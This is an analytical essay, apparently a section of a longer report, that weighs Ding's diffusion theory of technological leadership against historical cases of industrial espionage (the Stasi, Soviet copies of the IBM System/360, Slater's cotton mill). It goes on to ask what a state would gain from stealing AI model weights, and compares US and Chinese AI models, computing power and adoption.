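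Their own explanation combines skilled and mobile workers, research, and strong competition that pushed inefficient firms out of business. In 1930, American industry spent about ten times as much on research and development as British industry, although the American economy was only around four times as large, so the United States was well ahead in producing new knowledge as well as using it. The study mostly covers a later period than Ding's and does not test machine tools separately, so he could be right about 1870–1914 even if electricity later mattered less than many people believe.

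Earlier estimates put total factor productivity growth at 1.7% a year. Bakker and colleagues get 1.3%, chiefly because they allow for better-educated workers within each occupation. Some of what had looked like technical progress came from more schooling. This supports an emphasis on skills, but on the schooling of the whole workforce rather than the engineering courses that Ding stresses.

### Japan and the United States, 1960 to 2000

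By the late 1980s, Japanese companies made about half of the world's semiconductors and led in most kinds of consumer electronics. Ding finds that Japan's leading sectors grew faster than America's between 1960 and 1990. Many observers expected Japan to overtake the United States, and Gilpin noted widespread fears that Japan would monopolise the most important technologies of the age.

The economists Fumio Hayashi and Edward Prescott estimated that Japan's total factor productivity growth fell from 2.4% a year between 1983 and 1991 to 0.2% a year between 1991 and 2000. Over ten years, the first rate would raise productivity by about 27% and the second by 2%.

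Ding explains the failure by comparing Japan's leading sector, the industries that made computers and related equipment, with the industries that used them. The makers remained productive in the 1990s. Users such as shops, banks and other service firms gained much less than their American counterparts, and the gap in computer use between the two countries widened. He links this to training, since American universities had built up computer science as a separate subject earlier and on a larger scale, so ordinary firms could find more people able to write and maintain software.

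American data complicate this comparison. A study that Bakker and colleagues cite found that industries producing information technology accounted for about 54% of growth in total factor productivity in the American private non-farm economy between 1974 and 2012. All other industries, which were many times larger, accounted for the rest. On this measure, the United States gained a great deal from making the technology.

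Total factor productivity understates what users gained, because it leaves out what a shop or bank gains simply from having more computers. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that producing a general-purpose technology matters little.

Leading-sector theory can also be defended by choosing different sectors. Japan was strong in memory chips and consumer electronics, but the American firms Intel and Microsoft dominated the processors and operating systems of personal computers. If those were the leading sectors that mattered, the United States led them and came out ahead, so the outcome again fits the theory. Thompson's list also assigns the information industries to the United States, though with a question mark. Ding can fairly reply that many scholars named Japan before the outcome was known, and that a theory cannot fail if its supporters can change the leading sectors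 afterwards, but his own choice of technologies has to meet the same standard.

Timing is a further difficulty, because Japan's slowdown began with the collapse of its property and share prices in the early 1990s, before American productivity growth accelerated in about 1995. Slow adoption of computers would explain why a country missed the American acceleration, but less obviously why its own growth fell by more than two percentage points. Hayashi and Prescott suspected government policies that subsidised inefficient firms and declining industries. Those policies could also have slowed the adoption of computers, since a protected firm has little reason to reorganise, but the lack of skilled people would then be a secondary cause.

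### Was Japan simply too small?

In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, the political scientist David Kang argues that Ding overlooks two simpler reasons for Japan's failure. The first is population. Kang says Japan had 130 million people in the 1990s and the United States had 350 million, so Japan would have needed almost three times America's GDP per person to match America's total GDP.

Kang's other reason is culture, by which he means a country's politics, institutions and sense of urgency. Japan grew by about 0.97% a year between 1990 and 2019. If it had grown by 3% a year, its economy would have reached about $11 trillion instead of $6.2 trillion. He attributes the shortfall to an unwillingness to reform its economy and finds this more revealing than any difference in the spread of technology.

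Ding replies that national power depends on economic size and efficiency, not population, and that Japan was a real challenger. In the early 1990s, Japan's GDP per person peaked at around 85% of the American level and its total GDP reached 71%. He also puts Japan's population at about half that of the United States, which is more accurate than Kang's figures.

But Ding's two percentages are inconsistent, because a country with half as many people as the United States and 85% of its GDP per person would have about 42% of its total GDP, not 71%. The 71% figure evidently uses market exchange rates from a time when the yen was very strong, while the 85% figure adjusts for differences in prices. On Beckley's index (GDP times GDP per person), Japan scores about 60% of the American level with Ding's figures and 36% when both figures are adjusted for prices. Both scores are well above the 15% that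 Lind's median great power scores, so Ding is right that Japan counted as a great power, though Kang is also right that it had little prospect of becoming the larger economy.

Whether Japan's failure to overtake the United States counts against leading-sector theory depends on how a power transition is measured. Japan's smaller population is a good explanation of why its total GDP stayed smaller. On that measure, the case is weak evidence against the theory, because almost any theory would have predicted the same result. But Ding defines a power transition by productivity, and a small population does not explain why Japan's productivity growth nearly stopped. On his definition, the case still counts against the view that success in leading sectors is enough for a power transition.

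Ding's reply does not address Kang's point about reform, which is the stronger of Kang's objections and fits what Hayashi and Prescott suspected. Diffusion theory would be easier to defend if Ding showed that Japanese firms wanted to computerise but could not find the engineers. If they had the engineers but saw no need to change, Kang's account is better.

Kang also argues that China, with four times America's population, could match America's total GDP with only a quarter of its GDP per person. China would then have only a quarter of America's score on Beckley's index. Ding adds that China's GDP, at about 65% of America's, is still below Japan's peak of 71%. That comparison overstates Japan's position, for the reason given above.

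### How much three cases can prove

Three cases are weak evidence, even for a correct theory. A worthless theory with an even chance of fitting each case would fit all three about one time in eight. The real chance of an accidental fit is higher, because a scholar has some freedom to choose the technologies. Ding words his predictions for Britain with "and/or", so the theory passes if machinery, steam power or the factory system fits. If each of three technologies independently has a one-in-three chance of fitting by accident, the chance that at least one fits in a given case is about 70%, and the chance of this happening in all three cases is about 35%.

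These odds are only illustrative, and they overstate the problem because Ding checks timing, source of advantage and breadth in each case, and a theory is less likely to pass several checks by luck. He also gives leading-sector theory the same freedom, allowing cotton, iron or steam to fit, and finds that none fits convincingly. Still, he ends up emphasising technologies that most people would not have named in advance. Steam and electricity are the standard examples of general-purpose technologies, but he concludes that steam came too late to explain Britain's rise, and he relies mainly on machine tools to explain America's.

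Ding defends using so few cases by saying that he wants to trace the steps between a technological revolution and a change of leader, and there have been very few such changes. He is not estimating how much an average invention raises the chance of a power transition. Modelski and Thompson's history would add Genoa, Venice, Portugal and the Dutch Republic, but Ding excludes them because technology advanced too slowly before the Industrial Revolution. He also considered the Soviet Union but left it out because it led in none of the candidate technologies, so it could not help distinguish the two theories.

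The Japanese case is the only one in which the leader did not change, and Ding acknowledges its limits. Wei and Solingen see it as strong support for diffusion theory, but it is better evidence against leading-sector theory. It can show that leading sectors were not sufficient for a power transition. It is only weak evidence that the lack of wide use prevented one, because a country can fail to overtake another for many reasons.

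Ding limits his conclusions to great powers at the technological frontier and warns that catching up may work differently from forging ahead. A state that steals an AI model because its own are well behind is trying to catch up, so Britain in 1820 and the United States in 1900 are imperfect guides to what it would gain. Countries that took techniques from a more advanced rival are a closer comparison.

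## What countries gained from stolen technology in the past

Governments were stealing technology long before economists could measure the gains. According to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), two monks smuggled silkworm eggs out of China in the sixth century with the help of the Byzantine emperor Justinian. Silk factories soon appeared around the eastern Mediterranean, and China lost its monopoly. Few later thefts worked as well. Much of the difference comes from tacit knowledge, the unwritten skill of experienced people.

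### French spies and British coal

Eighteenth-century France wanted British technology, especially the new ways of making steel, glass and other goods with coal. In 1719, after the financier John Law lured British workers to France, Parliament banned recruiting skilled workers for jobs abroad. Later laws banned the export of textile machines. Harris (1998), in *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, examines how the French kept pursuing both the workers and the technology. Because there were few reliable textbooks or journals, spies had to talk to people. *The Industrial Revolutionaries* describes how spies who could not get into a factory waited in nearby inns, hoping to meet knowledgeable workmen and tempt them across the Channel.

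Machines were easier to transfer than coal-burning techniques. John Holker, an exiled textile manufacturer from Manchester, secretly recruited English workers in the early 1750s and helped modernise cotton manufacturing in Rouen. Coal was more difficult because its impurities can spoil glass and metal, and because it burns differently from wood. Workers had to choose the right coal, keep its fumes away from the material and judge the heat by eye.

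*John R. Harris* (1998), an obituary of the historian in Technology and Culture, sets out his explanation. Ordinary furnace workers had developed these techniques and taught them to younger workers on the job. Harris called such skills the "knacks" of a trade and wrote that "the essence of a 'knack' is its difficulty of communication". A spy could draw a furnace, but France needed experienced workers to run it. Harris thought that England's fifty-year lead in the Industrial Revolution depended crucially on them.

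Fuel prices are a rival explanation. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that coal was cheap in industrial Britain and expensive in much of France, so French firms had less reason to switch from wood. Prices probably explain why many French firms did not try to switch, but not why those that did try needed British workers. High coal prices may also have made the shortage of skill worse, since few French workers had a chance to practise.

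### Samuel Slater and American cotton

The young United States also went after British textile technology. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) mentions that George Washington and Alexander Hamilton endorsed a programme to obtain the industry's secrets. The most famous transfer was by Samuel Slater, who had been an apprentice in an English mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines. He emigrated in 1789, despite a ban on textile workers leaving, and took no drawings with him.

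In Pawtucket, Rhode Island, the merchant Moses Brown already had machines based on Arkwright's design, but nobody could make them work properly. Slater rebuilt them with the help of local craftsmen, and by the end of 1790 they were spinning cotton. Brown had the money and a rough copy of the machine before Slater arrived, so he had mainly lacked Slater's experience.

Slater also needed Brown and the resources of Rhode Island, which had merchants with capital, rivers to drive the machines, and carpenters and ironworkers who could build what he described. The technology was changing slowly enough that a copy of the spinning machine Arkwright had patented in 1769 was still worth building 21 years later.

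Even then, the American cotton industry stayed small until the trade embargo of 1807 and the War of 1812 kept out British cloth. Slater's knowledge gave the country an early start in one industry, which others then built on. The United States overtook Britain about a century after he arrived, and by then American manufacturers had developed important methods of their own, such as the machine tools that Ding emphasises. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) quotes the historian Doron Ben-Atar's claim that the United States "emerged as the world's industrial leader by illicitly appropriating" European innovations, which overstates the role of theft.

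### Measuring what East Germany's spies were worth

The best measurements of gains from stolen technology come from the Cold War. Western countries restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist bloc, and East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, used informants in Western companies to get around the restrictions. A Stasi database of 189,725 scientific and technical reports survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. It lists 2,968 informants, half of whom sent no more than about four reports each.

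Stasi staff had labelled every report with keywords such as "microcomputer" or "nuclear power plant". Glitz and Meyersson used the 2,000 commonest keywords to match reports to 16 industries and managed to place 151,627 of them. About 100,000 concerned computers and electronics. They then calculated total factor productivity in each industry in both countries and defined the gap as the logarithm of the West German figure divided by the East German one. In simplified form, they estimated

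change in gap over the next three years = −0.049 × N + other factors

where N is the number of reports received in the past three years per million euros of the industry's output. The other factors include patent applications, the gap at the start, lasting differences between industries, and events that affected every industry in the same year. An increase in N of 1.4, which is one standard deviation, narrowed the gap by about 7% over three years.

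The Stasi might have sent more spies into industries that were going to catch up anyway, which would make spying look more useful than it was. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the estimate using only changes in N that the Stasi probably did not plan, such as when a productive informant stopped reporting, perhaps because he had retired or lost his job. This made the estimated effect larger. They also checked whether the reports predicted productivity in 18 other developed countries, which never received them. The only statistically significant result was for Luxembourg, and it had the wrong sign.

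The table gives their 2017 estimates of how many times as productive West German industry was.

| West German productivity as a multiple of East German | 1972 | 1989 | 1989, estimated without spying |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 industries | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Computers and electronics | 4.8 | 5.2 | 6.6 |

In electronics, the gap widened despite the spying, but it would have widened much more without it. The published version of the study, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), estimates that overall East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3% lower without espionage, compared with about 6% in the working paper. Applied to the 1989 gap in the table, the newer figure means that East German productivity was about 35% of the West German level with spying and would have been 30% without it. Such a large revision is a reason to treat both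 estimates as approximate.

A gain of about 15% is large for a spy agency to achieve, and the American Economic Association puts the return at roughly €10 billion a year. But the gain took two decades of constant theft. The estimates for East Germany alone imply that an industry lost about half of any unusual gain within three years unless it received new information. At that rate, if a single theft raised productivity by 7%, the gain would shrink to 3.5% after three years and less than 2% after six.

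Most of the reports seem to have been of little use. Stasi evaluators rated only 2.8% of the items they assessed as "very valuable". Glitz and Meyersson found that these had by far the largest effect, while reports rated "average" or "valuable", which made up most of the rest, had no detectable effect. The weights of a leading AI model would probably count as "very valuable".

Stolen information also helped most where East Germany was already close behind. In the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gap, a report had about six times the effect it had in the quarter with the second-largest gap. In the quarter with the largest gap, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument about absorptive capacity. It also suggests that East Germany made a poor choice in concentrating its spying on electronics, where it was far behind.

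Espionage reduced East Germany's own research. When N rose by 1.4, patent applications over the next three years fell by about 0.16 per million euros of output, about half the East German average. That estimate is less certain than the one for productivity, but it fits what the historian Kristie Macrakis concluded from the Stasi's files, which was that its scientific spying failed. She argued that the secrecy spies need conflicts with the openness scientists need, and that the state spent resources on stealing technology at the expense of developing it.

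In comments carried by OODA Loop, a security news site, Macrakis says that copying worked for polyurethane and for IBM's 1960s mainframe computer but stopped working when East Germany turned to advanced chips. Meyersson describes espionage as a way to keep up and adds, "It's not a strategy to become a world leader." The two views are compatible, because a country can gain from stealing technology and still fall behind.

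### Copying the IBM System/360

At the end of the 1960s, the Soviet Union and its allies decided to model a family of computers, called Ryad, on IBM's System/360, the most successful mainframe of the decade. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) says they effectively reverse-engineered the IBM machines. *Time* reported that Soviet agents had apparently smuggled an IBM 360 out of West Germany, but the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) concluded that technical documents, both public and confidential, had helped more than the machines. The Soviet Union also owned some IBM computers legally and could take part in the main IBM users' group, where members exchanged programs.

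The designers copied the instruction set (the basic operations that every program relies on), the data formats, the operating systems and the layout of the control panels. They could not copy IBM's electronics in the same way, because their factories made different components. IBM's microcode, the lowest level of its software, was practically useless on parts that ran at different speeds, so engineers had to write their own. The bloc took about as long to duplicate the operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. Programmers found the work tedious, and computer operators sometimes needed English dictionaries to understand the commands.

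Published sources could mislead the copiers as well. The Soviet ES-1050 had circuit boards with 12 layers, when American designers typically used no more than four for similar parts. Western journals had praised multilayer boards, but the Soviet designers may not have noticed that American engineers were losing interest because too many boards came out faulty. Experienced engineers know what others have tried and abandoned, but such failures often go unpublished.

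Even a country that obtained a complete factory might not be able to run it at full capacity. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) describes a plant in Yerevan that the Soviet Union had bought from Japan, with extensive documentation, to make a type of computer memory. The plant could produce 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million, less than 5% of capacity. The reported cause was low-quality Soviet metals. The Japanese supplier handed over the plant in 1976 and stopped making that type of memory that year.

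*Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, a declassified American report, put the project at least three years behind schedule, even though copying was supposed to save time and money. The first Ryad machines went into production in 1972, when IBM was already selling the System/370, the successor to the machines they copied. The CIA estimated that the first two Ryad generations each arrived seven to eight years after the IBM machines they imitated. It estimated that the lag for ordinary users was about four years longer, given the quality, price and number of machines available.

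The bloc built more than 15,000 of these mainframes over about three decades, but it did much less well with smaller computers. In 1979 Soviet officials hoped to be making 1,000 of their main minicomputers a year by 1982. DEC, the American company whose PDP-11 they were copying, had installed almost 100,000 of that model by the end of 1981. The CIA believed that high-priority military and civilian projects had enough computers but that everyone else faced shortages and delays, which it expected to hold back Soviet industry and economic growth. A state can evidently meet its armed forces' needs with a copied technology that its economy hardly uses.

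The agency mostly blamed institutions. Factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk trying something new. Secrecy kept engineers from learning what others were doing, and customers got poor maintenance and had few ways to report problems. Officials also worried that widespread computers would loosen the state's control of information. These are intelligence estimates based on incomplete evidence, but they match what diffusion theory predicts.

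It is harder to say whether copying was a mistake. It gave the bloc a proven design and a large stock of software. Before Ryad, East German and Soviet attempts to use the same design had failed for lack of good components, which original designs would also have needed. But once the bloc had trained its programmers on IBM's system, it was committed to following IBM, and the CIA expected the lag to grow.

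### China before the AI boom

In 2015, the political scientists Jon Lindsay and Tai Ming Cheung described the steps a thief must complete to benefit from stolen technology. The thief must acquire the information, absorb it by finding the useful parts and getting them to people who understand them, and then apply it in something that works. Hackers can copy enormous numbers of files, but this mostly helps with acquisition and can make absorption harder if nobody has time to read them all.

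Some secrets need hardly any absorption. Kao and Tadepalli recount how a manager at the Chinese plant of Orbit Irrigation, an American maker of sprinklers, gave its pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor. The competitor used it to undercut Orbit without having to learn to make anything new.

Kao and Tadepalli collected 164 known cases of attempted economic espionage against American firms, 79% of them attributed to China. They compared firms that had lost secrets with other firms in the same industry. Within five years of the theft, victims' revenue and research spending were about 40% lower than they would otherwise have been. Firms that spies had targeted without success showed no such decline, which suggests that the theft itself caused it. That comparison is convincing for revenue but weaker for research spending, where the difference between successful and failed attempts could be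 due to chance.

They also found that ten years after the first known theft for China's benefit in an industry, American exports in that industry were 60% lower. Chinese exports fell at first and then recovered, with no net gain. This resembles the prediction of leading-sector theory that the victim loses sales and cuts research even if the thief does not become a leader. In the East German case, by contrast, Glitz and Meyersson found no effect on West German productivity, probably because companies in the two countries hardly competed with each other.

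Kao and Tadepalli acknowledge that the 60% figure is surprisingly large, and it covers years when American manufacturers faced strong Chinese competition for many other reasons. The result for China is even less certain, because Chinese exports rose in industries where the spying had failed, so something other than stolen secrets must have been affecting them. The study also includes only thefts that somebody discovered and reported. It provides fairly good evidence that theft can hurt the victim but poor evidence of how much China gained.

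Victims lost the most revenue in industries that spent relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli think this is because technology in research-intensive industries soon goes out of date, which makes a stolen secret worth less. AI companies replace their models quickly, so a secret stolen from them should also be worth less. But an AI company that earns most of its money from one model resembles a firm with one key technology, and such firms seem to suffer more from theft.

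### Why some thefts paid better than others

| Case | Tacit knowledge needed | Receiving economy | Speed of the frontier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French use of coal | Much, held by furnace workers | Few workers used to coal, which was often expensive | Slow | Long delay |
| American cotton spinning | Much, but Slater brought it | Craftsmen, capital and water power | Slow | A lasting industry |
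| East German industry | Varied | Trained engineers, little access to trade | Very fast in electronics | Higher productivity, but a wider gap in electronics |
| Soviet-bloc computers | Much for hardware, less for software | Poor components and support for users | Very fast | Seven to eight years behind |
| Chinese industry | Varied | Strong manufacturing | Varied | Victims lost sales, gain to China unclear |

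The American case shows that a country can overcome a lack of tacit knowledge if the right people move there. The Soviet bloc had plenty of engineers and documents, but it could not hire IBM's staff and its factories could not supply the parts. East Germany did worse in electronics, where the technology changed fastest, than it did on average. The cases are too few and too different to show which condition mattered most.

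Copying speed is easiest to judge against the time before a product is replaced. IBM introduced the System/370 about six years after the System/360, but the Soviet bloc took seven to eight years to copy each, so it was always more than one generation behind. Slater had two decades before the spinning machinery he copied was replaced. A thief can copy model weights in hours or days. Even if the thief needed a month to get the copy running and developers replaced their best models every six months, the thief could match them for most of that time. Staying level would require stealing every new model, which is closer to East Germany's two decades of spying than to a single theft.

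### How far model weights resemble a blueprint

Someone who steals a blueprint still has to build what it describes, and most of the earlier copiers got stuck at that stage. Someone who steals weights can skip it because the weights are already built. Copies of weights are also exact, whereas the Soviet ES-1050, a copied computer, ran hot, and some machines stood idle for long periods after installation.

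Software is the closest precedent for stolen model weights. According to the CIA, an unmodified IBM operating system ran without problems on the East German ES-1040, whose designers had followed IBM closely. Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on the Soviet-designed ES-1020, which followed IBM's design less closely. Weights are similarly easy to run on chips that have suitable software, but on other chips engineers have to adapt that software first.

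The silkworm eggs that the Byzantines obtained are another useful comparison to a stolen model, because the eggs could multiply and the Byzantines did not have to work out how to make them. They needed mulberry leaves to feed the worms, as a thief needs chips and electricity to run a model. The comparison fails over time, because the worms' descendants remained as good as anyone else's for centuries, whereas a stolen model stays the same while its competitors improve.

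Making a better model still takes tacit knowledge. The weights don't show how the developer chose the data, which training runs failed or why staff abandoned a promising idea. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) lists weights, training know-how and chips as separate things that China may want to steal. A thief can train stolen weights further on its own data at far lower cost than starting from nothing, but this is more like modifying an existing machine than designing the next one.

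AI also differs from every technology in the table because a stolen model could itself supply part of the skill that the thief's engineers lack. A capable model can explain a procedure, find faults and write software, including some of the software needed to run it on different chips. Slater had to come in person because a spinning machine could not teach anyone to repair it. How much skill a model could supply is uncertain, because it has learned mainly from its training data, which may not include a developer's confidential methods or the habits of a particular factory.

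Tacit knowledge may also become easier to steal. Lohn's example is the machines that print the most advanced chips, which are hard to build even from stolen designs and need engineers with decades of experience to keep them running. Companies that use AI agents now have a reason to write such experience down, because an agent can use only what it can read. If AI developers also record their failed experiments and working methods, a thief who steals those files along with the weights could get much of the know-how that once required hiring people, as France did with British furnace workers.

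## Where the United States and China stand in AI models, computing power and use

How much a stolen AI model would help a state depends partly on what that state already has. China is the rival American officials worry about most. By late 2026 its best models were months behind America's, and it was much further behind in computing power. Comparing how well the two countries use AI is harder, because surveys in each country measure different things.

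### A lead measured in months

Analysts usually express the gap between American and Chinese models as the time a Chinese developer takes to match an American one. In *America and China*, a November 2026 article in Freedom Frequency, the writer Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. Lohn told a congressional commission in April that Chinese models had tended to be about half a year behind. Chan testified to a House committee the same month that the lag was several months or more. These rough judgements broadly agree.

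The difference in ability between two developers' models can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. Suppose the length of task that the best model can complete doubles every eight months. A model from a developer eight months behind can then complete tasks half as long. If progress speeds up and the length doubles every four months, the same eight-month lag means that developer's model can complete tasks only a quarter as long.

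The lag also varies with the task. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington research organisation CNAS, notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of programming and science than on abstract puzzles. Comparisons also leave out models that outsiders cannot test, so they understate a developer's lead when it holds back its strongest model. In April, for example, Lohn pointed out that Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyber abilities, was not available for China to try.

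### How much copying has helped China

The gap may be so small partly because Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones. This technique, called distillation, is ordinary, and OpenAI sells tools for it. The American complaint is about companies that do it on a large scale without permission.

In a memorandum of April 23, 2026, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on the subject. China denies the accusations.

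A capable model can help a competitor train its own by writing training examples, supplying worked solutions to difficult problems, removing errors from existing data and grading the new model's answers. Grading simple arithmetic doesn't require an advanced model, but judging whether a large program still works after translation into another programming language takes a very good one.

Most of the evidence on scale comes from the American developers. CNAS reports Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, together had more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that these came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, or 50 to 133 billion per company if split evenly. By Epoch AI's estimate, DeepSeek used only 6.4 billion tokens of example answers to train its R1 model. An even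 share of the Claude exchanges would be about 8 to 21 times as large, which is a great deal of valuable training data. The difference is roughly one order of magnitude, although CNAS describes it as "orders of magnitude".

CNAS infers that the copying is worthwhile, because skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to invest so much in it otherwise. It also cites a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai who has urged Chinese AI companies to stop relying on shortcuts, and limited tests by Epoch AI in which distillation improved results on particular benchmarks. China also has few firms that sell expert-written training data, so its developers may get such data from American models.

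None of this shows how many months the copying has saved. A proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, and CNAS acknowledges that nobody outside the companies has the model or the data needed. The training runs alone would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Analysts also cannot infer the answer from what Chinese models do well. Their strength in programming is consistent with copying, since such skills may be easier to extract, but it is equally consistent with Chinese developers concentrating on the most profitable skills.

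The House Homeland Security Committee's claim that copying explains much of China's apparent progress is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. Copying has more likely than not shortened China's lag, but by an unknown amount. CNAS itself describes the benefit as helping China remain a faster follower. Copying also saves computing power, China's scarcest resource, because the American developer's chips do part of the computation.

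### Seven to one in computing power

Wang says the United States has roughly seven times as much computing capacity as China. He does not explain the figure, but it matches the ratio in Epoch AI's research collection *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power acquired worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

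The estimate relies mainly on customs records, which are informative because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but on these figures its average chip has about half the computing power of an average chip elsewhere.

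Smuggling is the largest uncertainty in estimates of China's computing power. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of the country's total, or roughly two million H100 equivalents in all. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* credits Google alone with about five million, or a quarter of the world's supply. The world would therefore have about 20 million, and China about 10% of them.

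The estimate for smuggling ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so China's share could be as low as about 8% or as high as about 15%. Even at 15%, the United States would have almost five times as much as China.

The gap in computing power is likely to widen. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei can't get foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. Wang thinks Chinese chips will need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones.

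American export controls have limited China's supply of chips, but so has Beijing. Lohn told the commission that Washington had loosened its controls in late 2025, but that by April 2026 China had bought none of the newly permitted chips. The Chinese government wants to support domestic chip makers and may fear depending on a supplier that could cut it off in a crisis.

Money also constrains Chinese AI companies. According to Chan, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI facilities in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms is about 10% of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Revenue matters a great deal in leading-sector theory, but it is a poor measure of use because Chinese companies charge less and give away many of their models.

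The seven-to-one ratio probably understates the US advantage in spreading AI through its economy. China has about four times as many people, so the United States has nearly 30 times as much computing power per person, though American data centres also serve customers abroad. Training a leading model also takes a large amount of computing power, whatever the country's size. Suppose the United States has 70 units of computing power and China has 10, and each uses 5 for training. The United States then has 65 left to run models for users and China has 5, a ratio of 13 to 1.

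China has two advantages. Small, efficient models can do many ordinary jobs, so a country with few chips can still give a lot of people some access to AI. China also has plenty of electricity. Wang says it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States. Much of this is wind and solar power, which runs only part of the time, but China is unlikely to leave data centres short of power. Thompson argues that the next leading country will probably be the first to move to a new source of energy. If so, China's electricity could matter more than chips. For now, though, China cannot use its extra electricity for AI without more or better chips.

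### Ding's case for a "diffusion deficit"

Ding argued in a 2023 article and again in his 2024 book that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. He called this gap a diffusion deficit. Most assessments overstate China's scientific power because they count papers, patents and leading companies but not how widely technology spreads.

Ding sorted the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, an international ranking, into those that measure innovation and those that measure diffusion. China's average rank was about 14th on the innovation indicators and about 47th on the diffusion indicators. He supported the argument with two historical cases in which observers underrated the United States in the late nineteenth century, when it was better at using technology than at advancing science, and overrated the Soviet Union after the Second World War, when it had impressive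 laboratories but spread their results poorly.

Ding compared AI skill infrastructure by counting universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, a rough sign that they could teach the subject to a reasonable standard. The United States had 159 and China had 29. Chinese firms had also been slow to adopt cloud computing, which lets a company rent computing power and software instead of running its own. Many businesses now use AI through the cloud.

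The argument is a useful correction to rankings based on patents, but high-income countries tend to do well on measures of diffusion, partly because their firms can afford more equipment. China is a middle-income country, so its rank of 47th on the index may mostly reflect its average income. A fairer test would compare it with other countries at the same income level. The ranking also gives small countries such as Singapore as much weight as large ones, although they are not competing to be great powers.

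Most of Ding's evidence also dates from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the count of 29 Chinese universities is now out of date. By 2025, more than 500 offered an undergraduate degree in AI. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a university can open a degree course without having anyone good enough to teach it.

### What adoption figures measure

Microsoft publishes the most widely used comparison of AI use across countries. Its *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) defines diffusion as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft estimates this share from anonymous data on its own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. The American figure was 31.3% in the first quarter of 2026. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the following edition,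 gives 33.0% for the second quarter. That put the United States 21st in the world, behind the United Arab Emirates at 70.1% and Singapore at 64.3%.

China seems to be further behind in AI use. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports Microsoft adoption figures of 15.4% for China and 26.3% for the United States, which appear to cover the first half of 2025. But Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft's estimates for China are less certain because its coverage is limited in parts of the country. Microsoft relies heavily on data from Windows computers, while many Chinese people use AI mainly on their phones.

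China's official internet survey, by the China Internet Network Information Center, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the whole population. Microsoft's percentage implies only about 150 million users of working age. The official survey also includes children and older people, but that cannot explain most of the difference. The true number is probably between the two, so these figures do not establish which country has the larger share of users.

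Anthropic's index of Claude use does not cover Chinese use, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so it cannot be used to compare the two countries. The index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. In the September 2025 edition the United States scored about 3.6, meaning Americans used Claude about 3.6 times as much as their share of that population would predict.

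Surveys of firms produce lower figures than surveys of people. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of American businesses using AI ranged from 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on a special edition of the same survey, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, but these firms accounted for 32% of employment.

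Both figures can be right because large firms adopt AI more often. Suppose a country has 90 firms with 10 workers each and 10 firms with 100 workers each. If 13 small firms and 5 large ones use AI, then 18% of firms use it, but those firms employ 33% of workers.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people in a November 2025 survey said they used generative AI for work. Many employees evidently use a chatbot on their own initiative, and the manager who answers the Census Bureau's questions may not know about it or may not count it.

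| What the survey counts | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| People aged 15–64 who used generative AI (Microsoft) | First half of 2025 | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Users of generative AI as a share of the whole population (official Chinese survey) | June 2025 | – | 36.5% |
| People who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% | – |
| Firms that use AI in a business function | November 2025–January 2026 | 18% | – |
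| The same firms, by share of employment | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% | – |

A dash marks a survey that did not cover the country.

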